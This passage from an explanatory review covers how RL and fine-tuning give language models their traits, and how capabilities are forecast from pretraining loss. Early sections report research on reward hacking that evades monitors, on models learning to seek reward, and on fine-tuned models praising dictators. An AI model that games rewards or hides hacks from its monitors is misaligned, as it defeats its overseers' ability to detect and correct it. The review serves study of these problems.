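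Penalising hacks in the answers has the same weakness when the detector misses some of them. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that avoids the penalty. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines the resulting weight changes to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, deleting those parameters also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. This result provides causal evidence suggesting that the detected and undetected hacks depended on some of the same parameters.

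A researcher should therefore measure the behaviour itself wherever possible, and treat the model's description of it as a separate trait. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) goes further and suggests describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions, because training strengthens or weakens these computations. "Exploit the test" and "mention the exploit" would then count as two patterns, and a penalty can weaken one without weakening the other.

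### Separating three causes

A trait in a finished model may have earned reward directly, come along with something that did, or been in the base model from the start. Three measurements help to tell these apart:

| Cause | Rate in the base model | Reward when only the trait changes | Rate when its link to reward is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded directly | Usually lower | Changes | Stops rising |
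| Came along with something rewarded | Usually lower | Stays the same | Stops rising |
| Already in the base model | About the same | Usually stays the same | Stays about the same |

For the second measurement, a researcher edits answers to change only the trait, then scores the original and edited versions with the reward program used in training. For example, deleting a confident opening from a maths solution leaves its reward unchanged if the program checks only the final number. For the third, the researcher repeats the training with rewards adjusted so that, within each problem, answers with and without the trait earn the same reward on average. Shuffling the rewards among the answers to each problem is easier and removes the link between reward and every trait at once, but it also stops the model from learning the task.

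A trait can have several causes. Suppose it appears in 4% of the base model's answers, 10% after supervised fine-tuning and 30% after RL, but only 12% if the same RL run uses shuffled rewards. Roughly 4 of the 30 points were already in the base model, fine-tuning added 6, and 18 depended on the reward. Repeating the run with several seeds would show whether the other 2 were random drift. Editing the trait in or out of answers and rescoring them would then show whether the 18 points came from rewarding the trait directly.

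The model's repetition of two ideas in the research experiment also had more than one cause. Those ideas already made up 40% of proposals before RL, and reward then amplified the preference for them. The shorter thinking was probably a side effect of rewarding ideas that ran successfully. The evidence for this is still only correlational, and a stronger test would compare short and long thinking that led to the same idea.

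Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but the same reasoning applies to its examples. In the insecure-code experiments, the fine-tuned model praised dictators, though nobody had trained it to and the original GPT-4o didn't do so on the test questions. Training the narrow trait seems to have produced the broad one too, through features that probably remained from pretraining. A low starting rate therefore doesn't mean that training created the trait from nothing.

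Public checkpoints let outsiders make some of these comparisons. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to detect reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. They used invented documents to teach checkpoints from an RLVR run the preferences of the grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then tracked whose preferences the model tried to satisfy as RL went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried this on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR but did not replicate the effect.

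One null result can't show that RLVR never produces reward-seeking, because the outcome may depend on the training. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* found that reward-seeking could win out even when it was initially very rare, provided that the RL tasks were diverse enough. Thinking about the grader can increase reward on every task, whereas a task-specific trick helps on only one. The rarer the trait was initially, the more diversity it needed, roughly following a power law. To test this in language models, researchers could start several RL runs from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint and vary only the number of different tasks.

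## Predicting capabilities before they appear

Predicting a model's capabilities before training is the hardest test of an explanation for them. Developers also need such predictions to decide whether a model will be safe to train.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its own codebase. It also used models with at most a 1,000th of the compute to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For this forecast, it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

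The second result is less impressive because it leaves out the hardest problems. Small models almost never solve such problems, so developers need forecasts for them most.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual procedure has two steps. The researcher extrapolates the loss, then converts it into a score:

- loss = E + A × C^(−α)
- score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

C is training compute and E is the value that the loss can't go below. In the second formula, b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Researchers often use the loss on the right answers to the test questions, since a model can improve at predicting web text without improving much at a particular task.

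Suppose three small models have losses of 1.30, 1.10 and 0.96 on a four-option test, and each used ten times as much compute as the last. The second drop is 70% of the first. If that continues, the loss is 0.633 + 0.667 × C^(−0.155), which gives 0.79 for a model with 100 times the compute of the largest one so far. Here are two curves that could turn these losses into scores:

| Compute | Loss | Score if the ceiling is 95% | Score if the ceiling is 75% |
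|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.79 | 79.8% | 69.3% |

The curves are nearly identical for the small models but differ by more than ten points for the large one. The small models' scores therefore provide almost no evidence about the ceiling, which could be as low as 75% if many of the official answers are wrong. An error of 0.03 in the loss also changes the score by about six points around the steepest part of the 95% curve.

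The forecast is even less certain if all the small models score no better than chance. On the tests where Du and colleagues found a loss threshold, models whose loss is still above it all score about the same, so their scores can't determine k or L₀.

The procedure works well in favourable cases. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from small models that took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four other tests, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores also varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint on the tests with larger errors.

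Meta used two steps to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was slightly too low. But Meta fitted the second step partly to finished Llama 2 models, so it did not have to extrapolate the whole score curve from tiny models.

Errors in the two steps can also compound. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, their direct forecasts were better than two-step ones for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

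### How often task forecasts hold

Averages over many tasks are much easier to forecast than single tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. An 18-point error is often large enough to make a forecast wrong about whether a model will be usable for a task.

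In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that task scores closely fit a simple trend only 39% of the time. On other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much, or jumped. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also change the kind of trend.

The 39% comes from an analysis that relied on small models, many of which may have been too weak for the harder tasks, so it doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed at frontier laboratories. But it is a good reason to distrust papers that show successful forecasts on a handful of tests. *Signal and Noise* found that forecasts have smaller errors on less noisy benchmarks. Researchers can therefore improve their chances by choosing what to forecast, but a developer worried about a particular dangerous skill can't.

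Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 4% and 5% respectively. The probability of the right option has doubled, and the loss on it has fallen by 0.69, but the larger model gets the question wrong because the wrong option is now more likely.

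In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score from the log-probability of the right answer, through its probability relative to the listed options, to accuracy. The relationship with compute weakened along the way because the later quantities also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how probability will shift among the wrong answers to each question.

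Open-ended tests avoid this problem but may need many more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues let small models keep trying a problem until they solved it. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 both look incapable on an ordinary test, but the difference between them can reveal a trend. The group used this method to forecast a 2.4-billion-parameter model's programming score almost exactly. The method requires a program that can check the answers, and it wouldn't help with a skill that small models never show.

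### Using other developers' models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders may not know how a laboratory trains its models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed using existing models instead. They collected standard benchmark scores for about 100 public models and reduced them to a few measures of underlying ability. A single measure captured nearly 80% of the variation between models.

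They then assumed two relationships:

- S = θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between model families
- ln(score / (1 − score)) = α + β × S, where α and β are the same for every family

A model family with better training data gets more ability from the same compute, but models with equal ability should do about equally well on a new task, whichever family they belong to. Suppose public models with S of 1, 2 and 3 score 2%, 5% and 12% on a test of agent tasks. The left side of the second formula rises by about 0.95 with each unit of S, so a model with S of 6 should score about 70%.

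Ruan and colleagues found that several apparent jumps in capability followed smooth curves of this kind, and that scores on simpler tests predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. Their method can use many more models than any one laboratory trains. But it describes correlations under existing training recipes. If a developer trains a model heavily on one skill, or test questions leak into its training data, the model can depart from the curve without any sign in its earlier results.

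### Bringing a jump forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast skills that small models don't show at all. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the sudden improvement that comes with scale appear in weaker models, and that with more fine-tuning data it appears in even weaker ones. They measured this shift with different amounts of data, then extrapolated to predict when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

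Suppose models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples start to beat chance at a pretraining loss of 2.40, those fine-tuned on 500 at 2.30, and those fine-tuned on 50 at 2.20. If the trend continues, a model given five examples should start to beat chance at about 2.10. The actual formula is more flexible, but the reasoning is the same.

The group tested this on MMLU, grade-school maths and two other tests. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would show the skill. A fourfold increase is small, since it lowers the loss by about 7% under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and laboratories sometimes scale up by far more in one generation.

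The method also assumes that fine-tuning brings out an ability that pretraining is already building. If 5,000 examples teach the task from scratch, the small model's success may poorly predict how a larger model will perform without fine-tuning. The trend across different amounts of fine-tuning data therefore matters more than any single fine-tuned score.

### Forecasting a chance of success

When learning a narrow skill depends on the random seed, researchers should forecast the probability that a run learns it, instead of a score. Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments suggest how to do this. Suppose that 1 of 20 runs learns a skill at 10 million parameters, 4 of 20 at 20 million, and 10 of 20 at 40 million. The log-odds of success rise by about 1.5 with each doubling, so the chance of learning the skill should be about 81% at 80 million and 95% at 160 million.

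A single 80-million-parameter model might then fail by chance, and its failure would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The estimates are also rough, since one success in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 25%. The method needs dozens of runs at each size, so for now it is practical only for small models.

Liu and colleagues reported the order in which skills appear. Knowing that order can suggest which skill to watch for next, but not when it will appear.

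### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI, and gives the longest public record of a frontier laboratory's losses. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model that began to produce notable mathematical results. Pachocki expects further gains in ability when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

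The unit is log-perplexity, which Raschka notes is another name for cross-entropy loss. GPT-3.5 therefore assigned the correct next token an average probability of 37% (geometric mean), the model at 0.76 assigned it 47%, and a model at 0.70 would assign it 50%. These differences compound with each token, so a model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 did at 0.91.

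TheZvi points out that OpenAI admits its held-out sample of code is small. The change of tokenizer could also matter. If a new tokenizer puts 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text as well as before will have a 10% higher loss per token, for example 0.99 instead of 0.90. Without a correction, such a change at GPT-4o would have hidden some real progress.

The pretraining loss curve is nearly flat for a long time. According to TheZvi, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. The models became much more useful over this period, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than lower pretraining loss.

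### Why the loss began to fall faster

In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

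One possible cause is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the leading explanation.

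Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat. Catching up may therefore explain much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve, though perhaps not all of the acceleration.

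Another possibility is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code without improving general prediction as much. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, got similar results whether he measured open-weight models on code, web text or a mixture. This makes the explanation less likely, but OpenAI's training data may have changed more than the data for those models did.

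The most important possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. A fall in loss can't show this, because human researchers working through a backlog would produce the same curve. The decline should slow once the backlog runs out if OpenAI was only catching up, but it should stay fast or become faster if AI is accelerating the research.

### Capability scores that didn't follow

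Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. If loss determined ability, capability scores should have shown one then too.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that reasons productively for 10,000 tokens can beat one that predicts each token slightly better but gains nothing from thinking longer. If OpenAI first improved how well its models used extra tokens and later the base model itself, overall ability could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

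The earlier history fits this idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which arrived while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. METR still presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

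### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring AI.

His main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures, with capability measured on an index called AECI:

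| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's loss would imply a score less than one point above GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends in the two companies' losses are comparable.

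Kaplan also warns that a laboratory could alter its measured loss by changing how it organises training or formats the evaluation. A laboratory subject to a limit would want its loss to look high, and could crudely raise it by making the model less confident. If the probability of a correct token drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but the token is still the model's first choice. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

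He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Anthropic plans to track several measures instead, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It describes its evidence as preliminary.

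These objections are stronger against using loss as a limit than against using it for forecasts, since a developer who wants an honest prediction has no reason to inflate its numbers. But the figures for o1 and o3 are a problem for both uses, because people deploy the model after reinforcement learning, not the base model.

### From a loss to a particular ability and a date

Pachocki arrived at the figure of 0.76 for notable mathematics in hindsight. TheZvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. The model at 0.76 also differed from earlier ones in ways other than its loss. A different model could therefore reach 0.76 without being able to do the same mathematics, or could do it at a higher loss after better reinforcement learning. To make 0.68 to 0.70 a real test, OpenAI would need to specify the tasks,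 the pass mark and the adaptation in advance.

Even if the range is right, its date depends almost entirely on which trend continues:

| Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (METR's rate before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.043 (rough average since GPT-4) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.156 (METR's rate since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

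If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, the middle row may be the best guide to the longer term. The scaling formulas can't show whether it is, because they predict loss from compute. Predicting a date also requires forecasting how much compute OpenAI will buy and how efficiently it will use it.

Ivanov estimated how much ability can change while loss stays the same. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and the release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement would have happened even if perplexity had stayed the same.

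The fit is close (R² = 0.90), but Ivanov did not test it on later models. Release date also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit on perplexity. Laboratories would then have more reason to focus on later training, so 6.9 points a year could be an underestimate.
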